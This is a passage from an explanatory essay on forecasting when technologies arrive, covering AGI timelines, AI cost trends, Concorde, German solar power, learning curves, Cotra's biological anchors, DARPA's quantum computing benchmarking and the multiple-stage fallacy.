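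These forecasts, however, are about the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas someone a month into a job usually relies on what they have learned about colleagues, customers and half-finished work. The causes of the trend are partly known. Companies have spent rapidly growing sums on computing power and have found new ways to train models. Spending can't grow at that rate forever, and nobody can plan when the next training method will be found.

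### Do language models lead to AGI?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed a known pathway in the strict sense. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" as the company had traditionally understood the term. He didn't list the steps. The strongest reason to believe him was o3, a model OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier. It was trained to reason at length before answering, and it did far better than its predecessors on hard mathematics and on the first version of the ARC puzzles. The industry had found a second way to improve its models just as people were asking whether the first was running out, much as chipmakers had done with lithography.

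Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, disagrees about how much is known. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that a system that can learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. He thought progress was coming to depend on new research rather than mainly on making models bigger. His main reason was that models generalize much worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in hours, while a model can excel on a programming test and then keep reintroducing the same bug in ordinary work. Sutskever indicated that he had ideas for fixing this but wouldn't discuss them. Outsiders can't check a pathway known only inside a company, whether his or Altman's.

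Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting, and he wants to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world.

In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued mathematically that language models are likely to get long answers wrong. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of n pieces is still right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, this falls below one half at 69 pieces. The argument is sound if e is fixed and models can't correct their mistakes. But halving e doubles the length a model can manage, and newer models often do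 correct their mistakes. METR's horizon grew more than 270-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, so a constant error rate hasn't been what limits these models. LeCun's record on specific limits is mixed. In 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly.

Many researchers share his doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which is the source of the three-quarters figure that Bouchard cited. The question was about scaling alone, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from scaling combined with one or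 two new ideas. The survey also predates every model in METR's table after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Since then, the optimists have gained another reason not to name solutions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". If AI systems can do the research, people don't need to know the solutions in advance. But this depends on whether AI can solve open scientific questions as well as it does engineering, and the doubts about generalization apply especially to such questions.

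In the chip roadmap's terms, Altman considers the remaining problems yellow. Sutskever considers them red but expects someone to solve them, perhaps late. LeCun also considers them red, and thinks that language models will never solve them and that a different technology will bypass them. METR's trend is evidence against the prediction that progress would have stopped by now. It doesn't yet show whether Altman or Sutskever is right, because a model can get steadily better at day-long software tasks without learning new things the way a person does. A better test would be to give models months of unfamiliar work and measure whether they need less help at the end than at the beginning.

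## Economic viability

Diallo's last criterion, economic viability, is meant to exclude technologies that work and have no unsolved engineering problems but cost more than anyone will pay. A technology is economically viable if it is worth more to its users than it costs to build and run. However, Diallo asks only for a "semblance" of viability "on the horizon" and defines neither term.

Whether a technology is viable also depends on whose costs and benefits count. It is viable for a buyer if it is worth more to them than its price plus the cost of switching, such as retraining staff. It is viable for a maker if sales cover the cost of production and, eventually, of development. It is viable for a society if its total benefits exceed its total costs, including subsidies, noise and pollution.

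Rodney Brooks wrote in *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) that the true proof of self-driving cars would come when their makers began to turn a profit. Waymo's half a million paid rides a week show that people will pay for its service, but not that the company makes money from it.

### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that cruised at twice the speed of sound and could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. It first flew in 1969 and carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. The two governments had expected development to cost around £150 million, but it cost more than £1 billion, partly because of high inflation.

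By 1967, sixteen airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but the options didn't commit them to buy. Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973, and most of the others followed. Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet. Its sonic boom also led many countries to ban supersonic flights over land, which ruled out many routes airlines had hoped to fly. The factories built 20 planes, including prototypes, and only British Airways and Air France flew them commercially.

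British Airways reported operating profits on Concorde in later years, but only after the British government had written off the development costs. The plane was viable for one buyer at a heavily subsidized price, and a large loss for the taxpayers who had financed its makers. A forecaster applying Diallo's criterion in 1967 would probably have judged that Concorde met it, because options on 70 planes look like more than a semblance of viability, although binding orders would have been better evidence.

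Some arrival events, such as a first demonstration, don't require economic viability, only a willing funder. The American government funded the Apollo program because it wanted to put people on the Moon, so the program didn't have to sell anything. Wide use of a technology, however, depends on buyers who keep paying for it.

### Two scales for market readiness

NASA's readiness levels end when a technology works in operation. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency could learn little from them about what happens to a technology after the demonstration stage, so in 2014 it published a six-level Commercial Readiness Index.

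| Level | Name | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypothetical commercial proposition | The technology is feasible, but nobody has commercial data |
| 2 | Commercial trial | A small first project runs on investors' and government money |
| 3 | Commercial scale-up | Specific policies support it, and some lenders begin to finance it |
| 4 | Multiple commercial applications | Several projects operate, often with subsidies, and publish results |
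| 5 | Market competition | Suppliers compete, and components become standard goods |
| 6 | Bankable asset class | Investors see little risk in the technology or its market |

Assessors also rate eight indicators, such as costs, regulation and the supply chain, because weakness in one can hold back a technology that is otherwise ready.

The Carbon Trust applied the index to German solar power in IEA RETD TCP's *Commercial Readiness Index Assessment* (2017). Bell Labs had demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but German solar power was still at about level 2.5 in 1998. It had almost reached level 6 by 2017. An early program for 1,000 roofs was too small to change the market. Cheap loans for 100,000 roofs worked better, and so did a 2004 reform that paid owners for their electricity at rates based on the cost of solar panels, with no overall cap.

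Those 19 years can't serve as a standard interval for other technologies, because they depended so much on German policy. The index is also subjective, so different assessors can give the same technology different scores. A high level doesn't mean that every manufacturer prospers. Chinese companies used the demand created by German subsidies to mass-produce cheaper panels, and overtook their German competitors.

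In the United States, the Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels (ARL) Framework* covers 17 kinds of risk, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Value proposition | Delivered cost; performance; ease of use |
| Market acceptance | Openness of the market; market size; the path from producer to customer |
| Resource maturity | Capital; project management; infrastructure; manufacturing and supply chain; materials; workforce |
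| License to operate | Regulation; government policy; permits and sites; environment and safety; community perception |

The last group includes public tolerance and the law, which Diallo's four criteria don't mention.

Tian, Mees and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial Adoption Readiness Assessment Tool (CARAT)*, ask assessors to rate 17 risks as low, medium or high, then look up a score from 1 to 9. They made the score fall steeply as the number of high risks rises, because even a few serious risks can stop a technology from reaching the market. A technology with 17 low risks scores 9. Three high risks reduce this to 5, and five reduce it to 1, even if the other twelve are low. They warn that a single number can suggest false precision, and recommend looking mainly at which risks are high.

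Their ratings for delivered cost offer a usable definition of a "semblance" of viability. The risk is low if the technology is already cheaper than its rivals, or is close to matching their cost and on course to do so within three years. It is medium if matching their cost will take longer but the path is clear, and high if there is no clear path without substantial further research. The ratings also consider whether the prices of key materials are stable.

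A medium rating seems a sensible minimum for an N-years claim. If the claim is about wide use, the path should also reach a competitive price well before the N years end, since people need time to buy the product. The other sixteen risks need checking too, because a competitive price doesn't guarantee that people will be allowed to use the technology or will want to.

### Learning curves

The usual evidence for a clear path to lower costs is a learning curve. The Niskanen Center's *Adoption Readiness Levels for Energy Technologies* (2026) describes the process behind it as a wheel in which companies that put a technology into use learn how to improve it, the improvements attract more buyers, and the extra sales bring more learning. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright measured this effect in aircraft factories and found that the labor needed for each plane fell by about 20% every time total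 production doubled.

If the first unit costs C₁, the cost of unit number x is

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b).

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20% cut per doubling, 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b ≈ 0.32. After d doublings the cost is 0.8^d of its starting value, so the number of doublings needed for a tenfold cut is

d = ln(0.1) / ln(0.8) ≈ 10.3.

Total production therefore has to grow nearly 1,300-fold. If it grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and the tenfold cut takes about 27 years. If it grows by 100% a year, the cut takes about 10 years. The result is also very sensitive to the learning rate:

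| Cost cut per doubling | Doublings for a tenfold cut | Years at 30% growth | Years at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 58 | 22 |
| 20% | 10.3 | 27 | 10 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 17 | 6.5 |

A forecaster who expects 20% when the true figure is 10% will be 31 years too early at the slower growth rate. The table also assumes growth continues throughout, but a product may run out of customers before its output has grown 1,300-fold.

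It can be hard to tell how much of a past fall in cost came from increased production. If cumulative production grows 30% a year and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 8% a year. Research that would have happened anyway could produce the same steady fall. Lower prices also increase sales, so falling costs can raise production as well as result from it. A government that wants to subsidize early sales needs to know how much those sales would lower costs, because the subsidy is wasted if costs would have fallen just as fast without it.

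Somebody also has to buy the expensive early units. German electricity customers paid for much of the early solar market. Concorde never had enough buyers for its production costs to fall far. At Wright's rate of a 20% fall in cost with each doubling of output, the twentieth plane would have cost 38% as much to build as the first, and a two-hundredth would have cost 18%, but building more planes would have done little to reduce fuel costs.

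### What AI costs

AI prices have fallen much faster than any learning curve in the table would predict. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the colored-grid puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, though ARC Prize later thought the true figure might be nearer $30,000. A person would solve one for about $5. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. Even on the lower estimate for o3, the cost had fallen nearly 6,000-fold, from 600 times what a person would charge to about a tenth of it.

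That comparison exaggerates the general trend, because OpenAI had run o3 in an extreme setting that generated 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. It never sold the model in that form. Crossing the $5 threshold also did not make any product viable, because few people need these puzzles solved.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated a more typical rate by combining benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions and about 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for programming was also about 5-fold, but it was based on so few models that the data are consistent with no fall at all.

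Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the top score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times more. Buyers therefore pay much less for last year's quality but more for the best available.

The first AGI would presumably be a top model, so its initial price would depend on the rising price of top models. The falling price of a given level of capability would start to make AGI cheaper only once it existed. If AGI initially cost $1,000 an hour, as in Steve Newman's example, and its price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would reach $1 an hour in three to just over four years.

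Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, going from $1,000 to $1 would take more than 13 years, with a margin of error stretching from about 8 years to 63.

The two studies measure prices differently. Gundlach and colleagues looked mainly at the cheapest models for a given score and counted all the text a model had to process to finish a benchmark. They found slower price declines when they included models that weren't the best value. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices from across the market and measured the price per token, a small piece of text, after adjusting for the model's ability. A newer model may cost less per token but more per answer, because it writes many more tokens while reasoning.

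The price per completed task matters most to buyers, and Zhu could not establish that it fell after adjusting for quality. This doesn't show that prices stayed flat, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. The data also included just 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman (2026) identified as the cheapest for their performance. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

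Model quality is hard to measure. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions some models may have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline roughly halved under two of the three methods. The choice of benchmarks mainly affected the estimated size of the quality differences between models.

Posted prices are also weak evidence of whether AI is viable for its makers. Large customers may get discounts that outsiders can't see, and a company can sell below cost to win market share. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the price decline to competition, which helps buyers by reducing the makers' margins. Better algorithms accounted for roughly a threefold improvement each year, which saves money for both buyers and makers.

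### The radiologists who stayed

Cheap, accurate software can still fail to replace the people who do a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

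In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology, 4% more than the year before, Deena Mousa reported that September in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. AI software was available, as American regulators had already cleared more than 700 products for radiology.

Mousa found several reasons why hospitals still needed so many radiologists. Programs that did well in tests often did worse on scans from hospitals whose images they hadn't trained on. Regulators held software that works alone to a higher standard than software that assists a doctor, and some malpractice insurers wouldn't cover a diagnosis made by AI alone. Reading scans took up only 36% of radiologists' time in one study of three hospitals, and the rest included advising other doctors and supervising examinations. Doctors also tend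 to order more scans when reading them becomes faster and cheaper, so demand for radiologists can grow even as each one gets more done.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The number of radiologists doesn't settle that narrower claim, because a hospital might hire more of them even if software read every scan better. But his advice was bad, since following it would have made a shortage worse.

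On the adoption readiness scale, the main obstacles were performance in ordinary use, regulation and the path to the customer, rather than delivered cost. Some of these obstacles can change. For example, the program ChestLink has had permission in Europe since 2022 to report certain normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A forecast that AI will take over a profession has to allow time for such permissions as well as for the software to improve.

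### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra based her forecast of transformative AI, which later discussions often treat as AGI, almost entirely on when a developer could afford enough computation to train it. She estimated the computation needed from several biological "anchors", including the computing power of the human brain and all the computation in the brains of every animal throughout evolution. The evolution anchor was about 10^45 operations, while training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23.

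Cotra then projected how fast budgets would grow, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much less of it better algorithms would need. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth in "effective compute". If the growth is steady, the wait is

years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth factor).

Ajeya Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that most of her assumptions held up but that this date now looks about twenty years too late. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she had expected. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, since algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had forecast.

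The review describes the distance to cross as about twelve factors of ten, which makes it possible to see how much the error mattered:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only the algorithm figure corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All figures corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's own date was later than the first row implies, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years. When John Crox put the corrected figures into a 2023 successor to her model, the result was 2030.

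Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, or improved 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found the opposite. Efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in AI prices, which fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

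She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model, but she used a single value for the rate instead of a range, so the model's stated uncertainty was too small. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that she might have adjusted other figures to keep a reasonable-sounding date. A reply pointed out that hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, so she had little freedom to choose her figure for it. The first commenter answered that she later shortened her forecast by changing several other parts of the model, so those parts were evidently flexible.

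*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects the review's main conclusion. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The review responds to similar criticism by arguing that the strangest anchors, some very high and others very low, largely cancel out. It adds that the result barely changes if you keep only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks that last hours or days.

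Nobody can yet tell who is right, because AGI hasn't arrived. Calling Cotra's forecast "twenty years too late" therefore only compares it with newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. Better data on spending and algorithms can correct estimates of when a given amount of computation will become affordable, but they can't show that this amount is enough for AGI or that anyone will know how to build AGI with it.

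## Applying the four criteria together

After judging a technology on each of the four criteria, a forecaster still has to combine the results into one answer. DARPA, the military research agency that held the driverless car races, is doing this for quantum computers, and thinks it more likely than not that someone will, by 2033, build one worth more than it costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did it for AGI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Neither used Diallo's list, but both had to consider much of what is on it. The verdicts differ partly because DARPA's forecast requires only one of several rival designs to work, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's requires every one of ten steps to succeed.

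### Three stages for a quantum computer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For certain problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking common encryption, it could in theory work far faster than an ordinary computer. Small quantum computers exist, but they make too many errors. In TechTarget's *Experts predict quantum utility by 2033*, William Oliver of MIT puts the error rates of today's qubits between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Practical uses would need rates between one in a billion and one in a trillion. Engineers hope to reach those rates through error correction, in which a group of qubits stores the information of one while other qubits are used to detect errors.

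DARPA launched its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in mid-2024 to determine whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033. A quantum computer is utility-scale if its computational value exceeds its cost. Companies go through up to three stages, and DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) gives each stage's length and maximum award.

| Stage | What evaluators examine | Nominal length | Maximum award | Closest criterion |
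|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A concept for the whole machine, with a plausible path to it | 6 months | $1 million | Known pathway, in outline |
| B | The research plan, its risks, the steps to reduce them and the prototypes needed | About 12 months | $15 million | Identified engineering barriers, and pathways past them |
| C | Real components and prototypes, which a government team tests | About 36 months | $300 million | Proof of concept |

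Economic viability has no stage of its own because it is part of the arrival event, but evaluators look at it from the start. *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Stoutimore, 2025) describes a 50-item Stage A checklist that covers cost and supply chains as well as physics. By July 2025 nearly 300 experts were working on the evaluation, many of them part-time.

In Stage B, a company must state which risks could stop it, how it will reduce them, and which prototypes would show that it has done so. This is close to the conditional forecast Diallo asks for, but better in that outsiders check the conditions.

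According to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2024), Stage C should end with the agency and the company agreeing that the major risks are low enough to finish the design and begin manufacture, so it doesn't pay for a finished machine. A company that entered in October 2026 and took the nominal 36 months would reach that point in late 2029, which leaves about four years to build the machine. DARPA can't pay more than half of what a company spends each year on developing the machine, so other funders have to believe in the plan too.

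Diallo lists the proof of concept first, while DARPA tests hardware last, because they want proof of different things. A proof of concept shows that the principle works, which small quantum computers had already done. DARPA's tests check whether the parts work and fit together well enough for a machine that pays for itself, which nobody had shown. Similarly, the energy gain at Livermore showed that laser fusion works in principle, but not that the parts are good enough for a power plant.

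### The verdict in October 2026

On October 7, 2026, DARPA moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into Stage C, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). The six companies use six different kinds of qubit, including trapped ions, particles of light and electron spins in silicon. DARPA's list, updated the next day, has seven more companies in Stage B and two in Stage A.

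Jacobs reports in *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025* that Joe Altepeter, who ran the program at the time, told a conference in December 2025 that every design faced "huge obstacles", though none that ruled out success. Altepeter still thought it more likely than not that someone would build an industrially useful machine, a conclusion he hadn't expected to reach by the end of 2025. His successor, Micah Stoutimore, called success by 2033 "likely" in DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026), and in October said the agency "increasingly" expected it.

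Outsiders can't check this verdict. Evaluators aren't allowed to disclose a company's proprietary information unless both the company and DARPA agree, and DARPA usually restricts publication of its own data, though it shares the results with other parts of the government. The verdict still deserves more trust than a company's own forecast, because the evaluators could examine several competitors' plans and weren't selling a machine themselves. But readers can't learn which obstacles the evaluators consider worst, or how likely they think any one company is to succeed.

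Companies have a reason to adopt the 2033 date because it came from DARPA. In 2024, someone asked the agency whether a company that expected to finish in 2036 should exaggerate and promise 2033. DARPA recommended that the company describe what it would build by 2036 and what it would have done by 2033.

The arrival event is also more modest than many people assume. Oliver told TechTarget that people who ask when we will have a quantum computer usually mean one that can do heavy scientific computing, and that nobody knows whether this is 10 years away or 30. Simulating new drugs, for example, could take another 20 years. These estimates don't contradict DARPA's goal for 2033, which he is hopeful about, because they are for a different machine.

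Even the modest event is imprecisely defined. DARPA measures computational value in dollars but expects companies to propose how to calculate it, and it didn't require applicants to prove that their machines would be useful. TechTarget's account of the definition includes development costs, while DARPA's one-line version mentions only the computer's cost. The difference could be large, as it was for Concorde. Diraq's chief executive, Andrew Dzurak, says that quantum computers already earn some revenue but are a long way from covering what they cost to build.

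### Six designs and a shared obstacle

DARPA says it is optimistic because the obstacles are "not common across technologies or across companies". The verdict depends heavily on this claim. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six designs in Stage C has a 15% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that all six fail is 0.85⁶, or 38%, so there is a 62% chance that at least one succeeds, even though each design on its own will probably fail. If a single obstacle determines whether all six succeed or fail, the chance that any succeeds is only 15%.

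The truth is probably in between. Suppose that all six designs need the same discovery, which has a 50% chance, and that each design then has an independent 30% chance of overcoming its own problems. Each still has a 15% chance overall, because 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. But the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.7⁶) ≈ 44%.

Adding more companies would help only a little, since the total can't exceed the 50% chance of the discovery.

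Some obstacles affect only one kind of hardware. Superconducting machines need several cables to control each qubit. Jan Goetz, who runs the Finnish manufacturer IQM, admits in Computer Weekly's *Finnish quantum computing champion IQM determined to make ‘impossible’ engineering breakthrough* that a system with millions of microwave cables "just doesn't work". He wants to move the wiring into the silicon. IBM also builds superconducting machines and has to solve a similar problem, but if both companies failed, that wouldn't stop a company that controls atoms with lasers.

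All six designs need useful programs. DARPA's solicitation notes that for most proposed uses, nobody has completed a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary computers on real work. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought in late 2025 that the main hardware building blocks were more or less in place and that the remaining hardware questions were about engineering. But he warned that making the hardware useful in practice would take new algorithms. If these don't appear, or if ordinary computers do the same work more cheaply, all six designs will fail DARPA's test. Stoutimore reports preliminary evidence that large machines could be industrially useful, which makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

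Justin Cohen, another DARPA program manager, has cast doubt on whether the designs are complete alternatives. He runs a program to connect different kinds of qubit and argues that "no single approach can deliver everything needed" for large, high-performance systems (Smith, 2026, *DARPA Advances HARQ With Performer Teams, Dual Workstreams for Hybrid Quantum Systems*). Cohen may have meant more powerful machines than the 2033 goal requires. If he didn't, the six designs offer fewer than six separate chances of meeting that goal.

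Quantum computing and fusion also both rely on money from Congress. IonQ's Stage C agreement is worth up to $300 million through 2029, but most of that depends on future appropriations, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. The 1976 fusion plan also made its dates conditional on appropriations, which never came. Private investment makes the quantum companies less dependent on Congress than the fusion laboratories were.

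### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both expected AI to advance enormously. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean such systems must be in use on a large scale by 2043. Steve Newman discussed the paper because its definition of AGI is so demanding.

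They listed ten things that must all happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last column below shows the running product of these estimates.

| Step | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
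| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

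In Diallo's terms, the algorithms and fast learning are mostly open scientific questions. The $25 limit is a test of economic viability, and the robots, chips and power stations are largely engineering and manufacturing problems. His criteria don't cover regulation, war, pandemics or depressions, which together cut the final figure by more than half.

The condition on running cost has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. They gave an 80% chance that the computation AGI would need is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's.

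The cost gap depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. That is at least 100,000 times lower, so with his figure the cost gap would roughly disappear.

### The multiple-stage objection

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities will nearly always give a small number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People give each stage a moderate probability because 98% feels overconfident. They also don't fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier stages had succeeded, and they overlook other routes to the same result.

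His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. One unlikely outcome can't show that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived four such stages is evidently stronger than Silver assumed, so his chances at the fifth should be well above 50%.

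The same effect appears in a simple calculation. If six steps are independent and each has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If the steps either all succeed or all fail, that chance is 70%.

For a case in between, suppose that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and nobody knows which. Each step has a 95% chance if it is easy and 45% if it is hard, so before anyone starts, each has an average chance of 70%. The chance that all six succeed is

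½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.45⁶ ≈ 37%,

three times the independent figure. Each success makes it more likely that the problem is the easy kind, so the chance of the next step rises from 70% to 79%, 86%, 90%, 93% and finally 94%. Multiplying those six numbers gives the correct 37%. Multiplication is therefore a sound method, and the mistake is to enter 70% six times.

When outcomes tend to succeed or fail together, a forecaster who treats them as independent will be too pessimistic about a chain of steps that must all succeed, and too optimistic about a group of rival designs of which only one must succeed. Most technologies involve both. For example, if six rival designs each need six steps, and every step independently has a 70% chance of success, each design has a 12% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 53%.

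Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and replied that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, since almost any AGI will need algorithms, chips and electricity. They also said that they had already assumed success at the earlier steps when estimating each probability. In a world on its way to AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. But they also expect more war and more regulation, because governments would feel threatened by machines that could take over most work. Assuming earlier success can therefore lower a later probability as well as raise it.

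This answers the general charge well, but some of the figures are still open to question. The 60% for robots is conditional on AGI already working for less than $25 an hour. AGI that cheap could do a vast amount of robot design, so 60% may be too low. The best defense of the figure is that cheap AGI might not arrive until 2041, and the two years left before the deadline may be too short to build the factories.

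The running cost and the growth in chip production are also closely linked, since both depend on how much computation AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needs little computation. So someone who raises the 16% because AGI might run on far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed should raise the 46% too.

### Three years later

By October 2026, events hadn't settled any of the ten steps, but they had made some of the technical estimates look low. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons is a reason to put the chance of finding the algorithms above 60%, but not near 100%, given LeCun's doubts about language models.

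The evidence on learning is more mixed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that many skills take people years of practice, with feedback after each attempt. AlphaStar got so much practice only because a computer can run many copies of a game at once. Nobody can run many copies of a new employee's first year in an office. GPT-5 also still couldn't store long-term memories.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of answering science questions fell fivefold a year, a rate at which it would fall a hundredfold in less than three years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to take 15 years to improve a hundredfold. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because prices also fell for reasons other than hardware and the best models became more expensive to run. Still, the 16% estimate now looks too low.

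No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI progress since 2023. If those risks were spread evenly over 20 years, three years without such a disruption would raise the final probability estimate only from 0.40% to 0.43%. The risk of deliberate delay may have grown, now that Anthropic's Dario Amodei is calling for the industry to control its pace.

Suppose a reader responds by raising the chance of the algorithms to 90%, of fast learning to 70% and of the low running cost to 50%. The final probability becomes 3.3%. If the reader also raises the robots and the chip production to 80% each, because cheap AGI would help with both, it becomes 7.6%. These changes are generous, but the result is still below 10%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted critics would find difficult to exceed with their own numbers.

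The definition makes a bigger difference. With the same generous numbers, the first three steps have a 32% chance of all happening, which is roughly the chance of affordable AGI if the definition doesn't require robots or mass production. Removing the limit of $25 an hour raises the chance to 63%.

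## Whether meeting the criteria predicts arrival

If a technology fails Diallo's criteria, a forecaster can say that nobody can yet date its arrival. This does not imply that the technology is far off, though many people infer a long wait from the fact that nobody knows how to build it. A forecaster who has no date should spread their probability over near years as well as distant ones, while one who says "far off" assigns almost none to the near years. "Far off" is therefore an N-years claim with a large N, and it needs evidence just as "five years away" does.

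### What Rutherford ruled out

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, told a British scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". The year before, two members of his Cambridge laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. Even if each proton had carried only 20,000 electron volts, the protons together would have carried more than 100,000 times the energy that the splits released.

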